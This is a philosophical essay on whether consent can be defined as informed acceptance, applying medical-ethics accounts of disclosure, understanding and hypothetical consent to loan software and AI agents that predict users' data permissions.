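# Consent as informed acceptance: defining it and testing it in automated decision systems

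## What does it mean to define consent as informed acceptance?

Consent is a person's permission for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon's incision, for example, may be battery if the patient has not consented to it. Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medical practice was once based on trust in the doctor's judgement, and Hippocratic writers advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. During the twentieth century, this approach was replaced by the requirement that patients agree to their treatment and know what they are agreeing to. The Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical research written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

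One natural definition of consent is informed acceptance: a person consents to something if they accept it, or would accept it, when they have the relevant information. "Acceptance" here means only agreeing, whatever the person knows when they agree. The definition explains why agreement that someone obtained by hiding a drawback seems not to count as consent.

Defining consent as informed acceptance particularly appeals to people who build automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people, or acts for them, with little or no human review. Examples include a program that scores loan applications and an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as booking a flight with its user's data and payment card.

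### The structure of consent

In consenting, one party permits another to do a particular thing under a particular description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. He has agreed to an examination, so his consent does not cover touching for some other purpose, even if the physician's hand movements are identical.

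O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that this definition makes consent narrow. A person always agrees to some proposition about what will happen, and that agreement does not extend to the proposition's logical implications, causal consequences, or finer details. Someone may consent to a genetic test without consenting to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would imply. O'Neill concludes that consent can justify rather little, because people consent to few things in the full sense.

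Suppose a woman applying for a loan ticks a box that lets the lender's software read a year of her bank transactions "to assess your application". The software infers from her pharmacy payments that she is ill and raises the interest rate. She agreed to an assessment, and the medical inference was part of it, but on O'Neill's account it does not follow that she agreed to the inference. Some decisions about her also don't require her consent. If the lender has no duty to lend to her, it can turn her down without her permission, because there is no duty for her to release it from.

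The purpose of consent is to release someone from a duty. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that valid consent cancels a directed duty, which is a duty owed to a particular party. If the owner of a painting lets a friend burn it, the friend no longer wrongs the owner by burning it. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, make the same point in terms of rights when they describe valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. Because "valid" means that the consent succeeds, a person can also give invalid consent, just as they can sign a contract that does not bind them.

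Consent can cancel a duty without making the act right. Healey imagines two surgeons who freely agree to have sex when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. They don't wrong each other, but they seriously wrong the patient. Even between the two parties, consent can cancel one duty and leave another in place. If a patient agrees to either of two operations, the surgeon may still owe it to her to perform the one that is better for her. The same applies to software that acts for people, at least where its operator owes the user some duty of care. A user who tells an agent that either of two flights will do has not thereby agreed that the agent may pick the one that pays its developer a commission.

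### The conditions for validity

Most writers hold that consent requires the person to have the capacity to decide, to act voluntarily, and to be adequately informed. Being informed involves both disclosure, which is making information available to the person, and understanding, which is the person's grasp of it. There must also be an act of consent, though how much of an act is disputed. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough or whether the person must do something outwardly. Medical practice requires some behaviour, but it can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

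Informed acceptance captures understanding best. It treats disclosure as a means to understanding, which seems right in at least one case, since a patient who is a specialist in the field doesn't need an explanation of what she already knows. How much understanding valid consent requires is a harder question. The definition captures capacity only in part. Someone who cannot understand the facts cannot give informed acceptance, but a bright twelve-year-old might understand every term of a loan and still lack the capacity to consent to it. If "would accept" can replace "accepts", the definition no longer requires an act of consent.

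The definition's largest omission is voluntariness, because someone can be fully informed and still be coerced. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, assumes in his cases that the victim has accurate beliefs about what will happen if he refuses. In one case, a bully sincerely threatens to smash a man's glasses unless the man lets the bully pinch him, and the man agrees. The man knows everything relevant, and more information about the bully's sincerity would only make him surer of his decision. His consent is still invalid, and the bully wrongs him by pinching him.

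A second pair of cases from the same paper adds to the problem. A customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case, he threatens to take his business elsewhere if the owner refuses, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times. Dougherty holds that the owner's consent is valid in the first case but not the second, although the owner knows as much, stands to lose as much and chooses as voluntarily in each. The cases differ in whether the customer was entitled to make the threat. Dougherty proposes that, with some exceptions, duress invalidates consent when the person has a legitimate complaint about the penalty that someone has attached to refusing.

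Computer scientists who have studied consent also require more than informed acceptance. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), a paper on how software agents should treat the people they affect, sets out nine criteria. Only two are directly about information: that the person's beliefs are true and complete, and that the party seeking consent does not mislead them. The others include that the person is paying attention, is of legal age, is not coerced and is not under the other party's power.

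People seem to treat information as important to consent, but not as the only thing that matters. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, a 2026 study, participants judged the consent of a woman, Jane, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their mean rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. These differences are large, but even the lowest mean is above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned slightly towards accepting Jane's consent when she had received no information.

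### Saying yes, knowing, and what one would have said

People who say that a customer consented may mean that she said yes, that she said yes knowing the relevant facts, or that she would have said yes had she known them. These claims are easy to confuse, and each requires different evidence. The loan applicant's ticked box proves that she said yes. To show that she knew about the medical inference, the lender would need evidence of what she understood when she ticked it. There is no record of what she would have done with that knowledge, because that situation never arose.

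Two applicants may tick the same box without reading the terms. The lender cannot tell from its files which of them would have accepted even after reading them and which would have closed the page on learning about the pharmacy payments.

A person may also refuse something they would have accepted if informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a capable adult who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Medical practice forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. Read literally, "would accept with the relevant information" means that he consents to the operation even as he refuses it. That is hard to believe. The definition misses that a refusal of interference with one's own body usually stands even if it is uninformed, although acceptance must be informed to count as consent.

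Philosophers call the consent that a person would give under stated conditions, but has not given, hypothetical consent. When doctors give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion she needs, the natural justification is that she would have agreed had she been awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines two objections to this reasoning. The first is that consent is a power, which has an effect only when someone exercises it. Knowing that a person would have consented is then no more useful than knowing, when thirsty, that there would have been water under other conditions. The second objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. The patient would agree because she wants to live, and that desire is already a reason to treat her.

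Enoch answers the second objection by saying that the doctor need not care why the patient would agree. Fear of death, love of her family or a half-finished philosophy paper would serve equally well, since each would lead her to say yes. He thinks this reply works better for conditions such as "had she been conscious" or "had he been well informed" than for "had he been rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept. That helps the case for informed acceptance. Enoch also compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion, one of them a Christian Scientist with a deep religious objection to it. There is surely some moral difference between them, and the obvious way to describe it is by what each would have said.

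The objection about unexercised powers can be only partly answered. Enoch distinguishes two things people value as autonomy. Non-alienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last say over what is one's own to decide. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, as it does with the two unconscious patients, but not sovereignty. If a father insists on having the salt and his daughter keeps it from him because she is worried about his health, she overrides his sovereignty even if he would have decided differently under other conditions, because the decision was his and he made it.

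The "would accept" half of the definition therefore has a smaller role than it first seems to. When a decision belongs to someone who is able to answer, we cannot replace their answer with a prediction that they would say yes. But we can still use what they would accept to check a yes they actually gave. If the loan applicant would have taken back her yes on learning one true fact about the loan, that is a reason to doubt that it released the lender from any obligation.

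### Why builders of automated systems like the definition

A program can look up whether a person clicked "accept", but not whether the choice was autonomous or a threat was legitimate. Defining consent as informed acceptance seems to turn a moral question into a factual one about behaviour, which is whether the person's answer stays the same when they have the information. A developer can hope to find that out by experiment or to predict it.

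Informed acceptance also looks like an improvement on current practice in computing, because it at least depends on whether people took in what they were told. Singh traces current practice to a 1960s doctrine called notice and choice, under which a company respects people's privacy by disclosing what it does with their data and asking them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. Singh objects that people cannot work out how companies will combine and pass on their information, and that they accept whatever terms appear because the terms are complex and non-negotiable.

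An AI agent that books a flight may need the user's name, date of birth and card number, and may pass them to a booking tool that somebody else wrote. A faulty or malicious tool might also ask for a passport number on a domestic flight that doesn't require one. But approving every item might take the user as much effort as booking the flight herself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, therefore propose predicting which data a user would agree to share. They collected data-sharing decisions from 205 participants in a range of imagined scenarios, and built a model that combines a person's own past choices with those of similar people. The model matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on its most confident predictions. With no history of the person's choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, and a history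 of just one to four queries raised its accuracy by 10.8%.

A system that acts on such a prediction relies on hypothetical consent, many times a day and without anyone noticing. If informed acceptance is the standard, the system is also predicting the wrong thing. The model learns what participants chose with the knowledge they had in the study, and Wu and colleagues report that participants often granted too much access or too little. Even a perfect predictor of those choices would reproduce the mistakes along with the preferences. A better model might predict what people would choose if they understood more. But predicting behaviour could not settle the whole moral question, however good the data, because Dougherty's nightclub owner gives the same answer with the same knowledge to a legitimate threat and to an illegitimate one.

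### Enough information, and who controls it

Even where the definition applies, it is hard to use. One difficulty is deciding how much information is enough. Nobody can know every fact about a loan or a software tool, so someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and it may be impossible for anyone to have "full information".

The other difficulty is that the party seeking acceptance, the proposer, usually also decides what the person learns, in what order and in what words. The lender writes the screen with the tick box, and the agent composes its own request for permission. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, makes the general point that when one party has a great deal of power over another, the stronger party can manipulate any indicator of the weaker party's wishes, even inadvertently. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice,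 feel and ask for in different settings. Even if this babysitter cares only about the child's wishes, choosing where to spend the afternoon may determine what those wishes will be.

Good intentions do not remove the problem. Nor does a rule against lying, because a proposer can still choose which true statements to make. Ideally, there would be a principled line between informing people and manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on the design of AI systems that help people pursue their goals, describes that line as very hard to draw, because people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence. Uncertainty about how much information is enough makes this worse. If nobody has specified which facts the loan applicant must know, the lender can leave out the pharmacy payments and still describe her as informed.

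## How much must a person know before their yes counts?

Most philosophers who have tried to answer this question had medical research in mind, because people who join clinical trials often misunderstand them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of US cancer patients who had joined trials. Of these, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires people to understand such facts, researchers have been experimenting on many people without their consent. That would be a scandal, but the research has continued much as before.

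Even some experts are reluctant to apply the requirement. Millum and Bromwich describe a 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt in which a panel agreed on the facts people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of biological samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants had not grasped all these facts, even after a review and a second test. For each of several facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away someone who had missed it.

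It helps to separate what the proposer must disclose from what the person must understand. Someone can understand an act, such as a needle going into her arm, but not its context (its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives). The loan applicant understood that software would read her bank transactions, but not that this might raise her interest rate.

### Consent as authorisation and as communication

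In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat valid consent as autonomous authorisation. On their view, people cannot authorise something as their own decision unless they substantially understand what it is, what it is for, what its risks are and what else they could do. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty points out that valid consent does not therefore require disclosure, because a patient may already know enough, though her surgeon may still have a duty to talk to her.

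Understanding alone does not explain which consents are valid. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees. Another researcher also knows about C but doesn't mention it, and her volunteer agrees too. The first volunteer's consent seems valid and the second's does not, even though both volunteers understand exactly the same things.

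It is hard to explain this difference by what the volunteers understand. If they must understand everything relevant to their decision, nobody can consent to an experiment, because researchers run experiments to find out what nobody yet knows. If they need only understand what the researcher knows, it is unclear why her knowledge should affect whether they understand what they are agreeing to. Faden and Beauchamp also require consent to be substantially free of other people's control, so they could reply that the silent researcher arguably controls her volunteer. But they would then have to accept that disclosure can matter to validity for a reason other than understanding.

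Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), start from communication instead. According to Dougherty's summary, they hold that consent presupposes a successful exchange, in which one party understands what the other has to disclose, so disclosure and understanding cover the same facts. An example from Millum and Bromwich shows that this is at least partly right. A patient who mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic, and says "yes", has not permitted the blood draw.

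It is less clear why the exchange has to cover risks and purposes as well as the act. A patient who agrees to a blood test without knowing why the doctor wants it still understands what will happen to his arm. The account also has an odd consequence. If communication fails whenever the listener does not take in the message, a patient can void his own consent by daydreaming through a good explanation, and his surgeon would then be operating without permission.

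### Telling people more than they must grasp

Gopal Sreenivasan's article *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2003) separates disclosure from comprehension. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reports Sreenivasan's view that informed consent consists of a duty to disclose and a duty to obtain voluntary agreement. Researchers disclose in the hope that people will understand, but it does not follow that people must understand for their consent to be valid.

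Sreenivasan's argument concerns trials that an independent committee has approved and that offer participants more benefit than risk. He reasons that people need to understand risks to protect their interests, and that in such a trial their interests are safe even if they don't understand the risks. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials are like this. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra scans, biopsies or blood draws, which carry some risk and do the patient no good. In the few trials that do fit, a patient who thinks the research is for her own benefit is right, so there is no misunderstanding to excuse. This defeats Sreenivasan's argument, but researchers may still owe people more information than they need to understand in order to consent.

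Millum and Bromwich defend that idea by giving each requirement its own basis. They argue that disclosure is required to avoid illegitimate control over someone else's decision. A researcher who withholds a relevant fact decides what the volunteer can consider, and so takes over part of a choice that belongs to him. The researcher must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. This holds even if her motive for withholding it is kind. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were, because they thought the word "cancer" would cause needless fear. Bromwich and Millum point out that this worry suggests the researchers thought the fact might lead a patient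 to refuse.

The volunteer needs to understand much less, because the question here is only whether he has performed the act of consenting. He must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. He does not need to know the risks or purposes. For example, a person can agree to lend her car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it, but she must know what the borrower is asking for.

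Even this short list is hard to apply to the loan applicant. Millum and Bromwich think people must understand an act in terms of the rights they are giving up. If the applicant has a right that the lender not draw conclusions about her health, she had to understand that she was waiving it, and she did not. If she has no such right, the lender only had to tell her about the inference in terms she could follow. Which case applies depends on what rights people have over the conclusions others draw from their data, which the theory of consent does not settle.

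The account can look too permissive. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains everything, then signs knowing little more than that surgeons will open his skull and put something in. They agree that enrolling him may be wrong, but attribute this to a separate duty to help people decide well, which grows with the stakes. This reply works for doctors, but a lender may owe its customers no such duty, which would leave an applicant as inattentive as Billy without protection.

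If a researcher has not kept up with the journals and does not know about a published risk, Millum and Bromwich say that she has failed in a professional duty, but not that the consent is invalid. She cannot control a decision with information she lacks. But they count deliberate ignorance as a form of control. Perhaps nobody at the lender has ever looked into what its software infers from a year of transactions. On this view, the less the staff know, the less they have to disclose, unless they deliberately avoided finding out.

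### When an omission explains the yes

Dougherty's account deals better with ignorance. He thinks information matters to consent for several separate reasons, and he introduces the main one with a case adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that does not involve consent. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who chooses to take a shortcut through the site is injured by the waste. Whether his choice shifts responsibility away from the officials depends not only on what he was thinking, but also on whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger and publicised the risks. Dougherty says the officials had "facilitative duties", meaning duties to put people in a good enough position to choose.

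He derives the Facilitative Duty Principle from this. Suppose one party breaches a duty to help another person make a decision, and the breach explains why the person chose as they did. That party then cannot use the choice to justify interfering with the person's body, property or anything else the person has authority over.

In a case called Uninformed, a physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. The physician breached a duty to disclose this effect, and the patient signed because he did not know about it. The physician therefore cannot use the signature to justify the operation, and wrongs the patient by operating.

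In another case, Sedative, a physician gives an anxious patient a drug known to make people think less clearly and worry less about risk, and the patient agrees to an operation because of these side effects. Even if the physician discloses everything, the consent is invalid because the physician brought it about by putting the patient in a worse position to decide. A single principle thus covers withholding facts, dulling someone's judgement and some kinds of threat.

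The word "explains" makes validity a matter of causation. The physician's failure to disclose something invalidates the patient's consent only if the patient said yes as a result. Suppose that the man in Uninformed had not minded becoming sterile and would have signed anyway. The physician's silence would still have been wrong, but it would not have got him to agree. He could complain of negligence, because the physician took the risk that the missing fact would have changed his mind. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light does something wrong even if nobody is crossing, but it is not the wrong of hitting someone. Dougherty distinguishes treating a person negligently from treating them against their expressed will.

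Two loan applicants may accept after reading the same screen, which does not mention the pharmacy payments. Had it mentioned them, one would still have accepted and the other would have refused. If the lender owed them this fact, the omission invalidates only the consent of the applicant who would have refused, even though the lender treated both the same way. The lender therefore cannot establish that it has valid consent just by reviewing its own conduct. It is also not enough to ask what an applicant would have done had she known the missing fact. Someone who never reads the screen might also have refused had she known about the pharmacy payments, but she would not have seen a line about them on the screen, so the omission does not explain why she accepted.

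The duty to disclose has limits. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, without knowing that its radioactivity is dangerous, with one who does so in 2000 and keeps quiet about the danger. Only the later researcher's silence invalidates consent. But the duty covers what we can reasonably expect people to know, not just what they do know. If we could reasonably expect the lender's staff to check what their software infers, their ignorance is no defence.

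The duty to disclose must also exist at least partly for the sake of the person's decision. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who hides a donation that campaign rules require candidates to declare. A neighbour invites the candidate to dinner, but would not have done so had she known about the donation. The invitation resulted from the candidate's breach of a duty to disclose, but the candidate is not trespassing in her home, because the rule exists to inform the public about who funds politicians, not to help her decide whom to invite. Similarly, a company that failed to send a regulator a required report about its software would not thereby lose every customer's consent.

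Dougherty adds a requirement that applies even when no one has failed in a duty. A refugee is trapped in a partly destroyed shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at a 50% risk of paralysis, wait for engineers at a 10% risk of a fatal collapse, or prop up the building, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic can only convey by gesture the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has breached no duty, but Dougherty denies that the consent is valid, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests. Valid consent therefore requires a person to actually understand some central facts about risks and alternatives, whatever the other party has done.

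Under Millum and Bromwich's conditions, the refugee seems to understand enough, since the gesture conveys the act. The example distinguishes the two views less clearly than it seems to, because a conscientious medic would consider the refugee's interests either way.

### Deal-breakers

None of these accounts is quite informed acceptance, on which a yes counts if the person would still give it knowing the relevant facts. The closest is an earlier view of Dougherty's, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He calls a feature of a sexual encounter a deal-breaker if it makes a person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. He argues that if someone lies about a deal-breaker to get sex, the other person has not validly consented. Similarly, if you let someone dye your hair chestnut brown and they secretly use pink dye, you have not consented to what they did, because you permitted brown dye.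 Dougherty concludes that since sex without valid consent is seriously wrong, getting sex through such a lie is too, even if the lie was about something like hair colour or occupation.

His explanation is that people give up only the rights they intend to give up, and that their intentions have limits they never think about. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy does not intend to buy one with rabies, even if she never thinks about rabies. Consent therefore covers an event only if the person would still be willing to go along with it given all its features, including those she doesn't know about.

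Many people find this far too strict. In an example from *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018), Owen agrees to sex with Riya, who has pretended to like his favourite band. It is hard to believe that this lie could void his consent. Dougherty answers that each person decides which features of a sexual encounter matter, and that dismissing some as trivial replaces that person's values with other people's. Bromwich and Millum reject his explanation but accept his verdict. They argue that if Owen has made it clear that the band is decisive for him, Riya's lie controls his decision.

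Others have tried to distinguish between kinds of lies. According to Bromwich and Millum, Manson thinks that only lies about strong deal-breakers invalidate consent, and that a deal-breaker is weak if the person would not have minded had things been slightly different. Bromwich and Millum reply that a woman whose partner lied about being married can take little comfort from knowing that she would have accepted it in slightly different circumstances. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue that the deceived person's consent is valid but is not consent to the act that took place. They use conventions about meaning to distinguish secret condom removal from white lies.

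The objection about trivial facts is stronger where nobody has lied. In a case Dougherty raises himself, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid and says Candace has a full excuse.

Bromwich and Millum think this demands too much. There is probably some fact about any near stranger that would put a person off sleeping with them, so a couple after a good first date would have to spend an hour going through the possibilities. The view also makes it hard to tell invalid consent from regret. If Riya knowingly sleeps with a married man and afterwards feels far worse than she expected, she too was ignorant of something that would have stopped her. And a single fact might put her off even if she would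 still say yes knowing everything. Owen's taste in television could be a deal-breaker until she learned that he always stands up to bullies.

These objections also apply to informed acceptance. If a yes counts only when the person would still have given it knowing the facts, Courtney's does not count. Under the Facilitative Duty Principle, what would have changed the answer matters only where someone has failed in a duty, and Candace had no duty to disclose what she could not have been expected to know. Dougherty's later paper reaches the opposite verdict in a similar case. A dinner guest belongs to a foundation whose members the host would never knowingly have invited, yet Dougherty says the host's consent is valid. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier explanation, but it seems the better judgement. A fact that would have reversed someone's yes counts against it mainly when the proposer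 had a duty to disclose that fact.

### Surprises, and people who would rather not know

Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees with almost no idea what Taylor will do. This is a problem for any account that requires people to understand the act they consent to. Dougherty replies that Cameron has a rough range of acts in mind. A punch would be a surprise, but Cameron could fairly complain of not having agreed to it. The reply is less convincing if Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers contract, which Cameron didn't know was possible. One could say that Cameron has not consented to this act but has expressed a wish for a new experience, which is enough when consent is impossible. Dougherty leans towards this second reply but finds the debate so evenly balanced that he only tentatively requires people to understand the act.

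Disclosure is easier in this case because Cameron has released Taylor from the duty to explain. A user who asks an AI agent to book a surprise weekend releases the agent from the same duty. She has agreed to a range of hotels she might expect, but not to the agent spending her savings.

Some people decline information for reasons other than wanting a surprise. Bromwich and Millum describe Gabriel, who has taken part in half a dozen trials. He stops reading the consent form after a couple of paragraphs and tells Dr Chang that he trusts her judgement better than his own. She is willing and able to explain the study, so in their view he has had a fair opportunity to understand it, and his consent may be valid. Faden and Beauchamp's account seems to count against his consent, because he understands little of what he is authorising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that information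 is the patient's right and not his duty, so he can autonomously give it up. It adds that such waivers are easier to accept if the person can take them back.

Dougherty also allows people to accept the risk of not knowing, within limits. A patient who cannot follow an explanation of an operation's side effects can still know that they are likely but minor, and accept them on that basis. The trapped refugee could not do this because they had no idea how large the risk was or what the alternatives were. By the same reasoning, a user who tells an agent to stop asking for permission should know roughly how likely it is to make a mistake and how much harm a mistake could do.

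Some people ignore a clear explanation. Dawn, in another of Bromwich and Millum's examples, wants to join an asthma study. The form is easy to read, but after two minutes she gets bored and goes back to the television. She tells the researcher that it seems straightforward. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be valid if he has disclosed everything properly, though she may have made a poor decision. Dougherty largely agrees. If the officials at the waste site put up a sign listing the dangers and the pedestrian reads only the word "Warning", he cannot blame them for his ignorance. But Dougherty still requires a minimum understanding of major risks, so Billy's consent to the brain implant seems invalid on Dougherty's account, while on Millum and Bromwich's it is valid, even if the doctor should not act on it.

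A proposer has less excuse when it knows that people will not read or will misunderstand what it discloses. Millum and Bromwich observe that long consent forms look like the terms and conditions that people accept without a glance, so the format suggests that people aren't expected to read them. Bromwich and Millum also imagine a doctor who learns that patients often mistake research for treatment but keeps explaining her studies as before. They argue that she has failed in her duty to disclose, because knowing how people misunderstand gives her a new power over their decisions. A lender that logs how many seconds each applicant spends on the screen has the same kind of knowledge.

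### What a system would have to record

These philosophers wrote about surgeons, researchers and lovers, but their conditions for consent also imply what a lender's software would have to record about a loan applicant.

| Account | What the system would have to record | Hardest part to record |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous authorisation | Evidence that she understood what the software does, its purpose, its main risks and benefits, and her alternatives | Her understanding, which a ticked box does not show |
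| Successful communication | What the lender told her, and evidence that she took it in | Whether she and the lender understood the same thing |
| Broad disclosure, minimal understanding | What the lender knew and had reason to think mattered to her; what it told her, and how; any choice she made not to hear more; evidence that she knew what she was permitting and how to refuse | What the lender's staff knew |
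| Facilitative duties plus a minimum of understanding | What the lender knew or should have known; what it told her; any choice she made not to hear more; whether a breach of its duties led her to accept; evidence that she grasped the main risks and alternatives | Whether an omission caused her yes |
| Deal-breaker view | Every feature of the processing that would have made her refuse | Features that neither she nor the lender has thought of |

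## Can "full information" serve as the standard?

Under all of these accounts, somebody has to decide which facts the loan applicant needs, and in practice that is usually the lender. A bolder version of informed acceptance avoids this decision by holding that she consents to the lender's processing if a version of her who knew everything would accept it. Facts she doesn't care about wouldn't affect that version's answer, and any fact that would affect it is already included, even if neither the applicant nor the lender has ever thought of it.

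### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers developed full-information theories as accounts of what is good for a person, not of consent. They wanted to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Her good cannot simply be whatever she wants. But *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) points out that if her good had nothing to do with her wants, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. According to full-information theories, her good is what she would want if she knew more.

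Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), defines a person's rational desires as those she would have after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt allowed only information available at the time. He also excluded rewards, evaluative language and the prestige of the speaker, so his procedure already rules out some kinds of persuasion. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Velleman recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

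In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of himself, his circumstances and the laws of nature. He calls the result A+. Railton idealises A because people already have doubts about their own desires. In a passage quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), he says that someone may want a thing and still wonder whether it is part of her good, typically because she feels she knows too little about it or about herself. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew.

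People can consent to what is bad for them, so a theory of someone's good is not a theory of consent. The loan applicant might knowingly take on a ruinous debt to save her brother's business. But the strong definition of consent relies on the same imaginary, fully informed person as Brandt's and Railton's theories, so most of the objections to them also apply to it.

### Whether one person could take it all in

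Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is "unworkable". To judge which life would be best for her, a person must know what each life would be like, and a description is often a poor substitute for experience. She would therefore have to live each life, but if she lives them one after another and remembers them, her memories will distort the later ones. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer, whose life nobody can experience from the inside while remembering many others.

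Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. She would have many verdicts, reached with different values, and no obvious way to decide which to trust. Sobel suggests that she might go mad, or conclude that her actual, limited self would be better off dead.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A timid person and a daring one would experience the same sea voyage differently, and nobody can be both at once. Rosati therefore doubts that a fully informed person is possible.

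One reply is that these arguments demand too much. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper on the forum LessWrong, traces his conclusion to the premise that the informed self must never err. It also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who thinks the ranking of lives should be accurate but need not be perfectly precise. People compare flavours of ice cream without being sure they have done each one justice. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, allows that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. That is probably right, but someone would then have to decide how much information is enough, which the full-information requirement was meant to avoid.

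The objection has less force against consent than against theories of the good. The loan applicant only has to compare borrowing on these terms with not borrowing, which she can do without having lived as anyone else. The objection matters more when consenting would change the person who consents. If Billy's brain implant might alter his moods and tastes, the informed Billy has to know what it is like both to be changed in this way and not to be. He can't learn that from a leaflet or from any experience available to him before the operation.

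### Same facts, different answers

Even if someone could take in all the facts, there would be many ways to represent them, in words or pictures for instance, and Velleman objects that the person's desires may respond differently to each. Brandt's requirement of vividness does not help much. A table of repayments and a film about a family losing its home can both be vivid and accurate, and a loan applicant might accept after seeing the table but refuse after seeing the film. "Full information" specifies what she knows but not how it is presented, so whoever chooses the presentation may also determine whether she accepts. Anyone who uses idealised reflection as a baseline for detecting manipulation has the same problem.

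The order in which someone learns things may also matter, because Brandt and Railton both allow information to change what people want, and no rule ensures that her wants end up the same whichever order she learns things in. Probability theory does ensure this for an ideal reasoner's beliefs. If *a* and *b* are two pieces of evidence and *h* is a hypothesis, then P(*h* | *a*, *b*) = P(*h* | *b*, *a*), so someone who updates by the rules of probability ends up with the same beliefs whichever she learns first. We could therefore ignore the order if information changed only her beliefs and left her basic wants fixed.

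Suppose a hospital asks a woman to give a kidney to a stranger. She meets him, comes to care about him, and then reads about the possible complications, which she now considers a risk worth taking, so she agrees. Had she read about the complications first, she might have gone to the meeting looking for a reason to refuse, never come to care about him, and said no. She ends up with the same facts either way, but her answer depends on the order in which she learns them.

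A commenter on the LessWrong summary suggests accepting this result. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. A theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't classify every head. This answer is harder to accept for consent, because the surgeon must either take the kidney or leave it. A cautious rule would count a yes only if it holds up under every reasonable way of ordering and presenting the information. This would at least stop a proposer from relying on the one presentation that worked. But someone has to decide which presentations are reasonable, and if there are many, very few decisions to donate a kidney would pass.

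### From informed chooser to informed adviser

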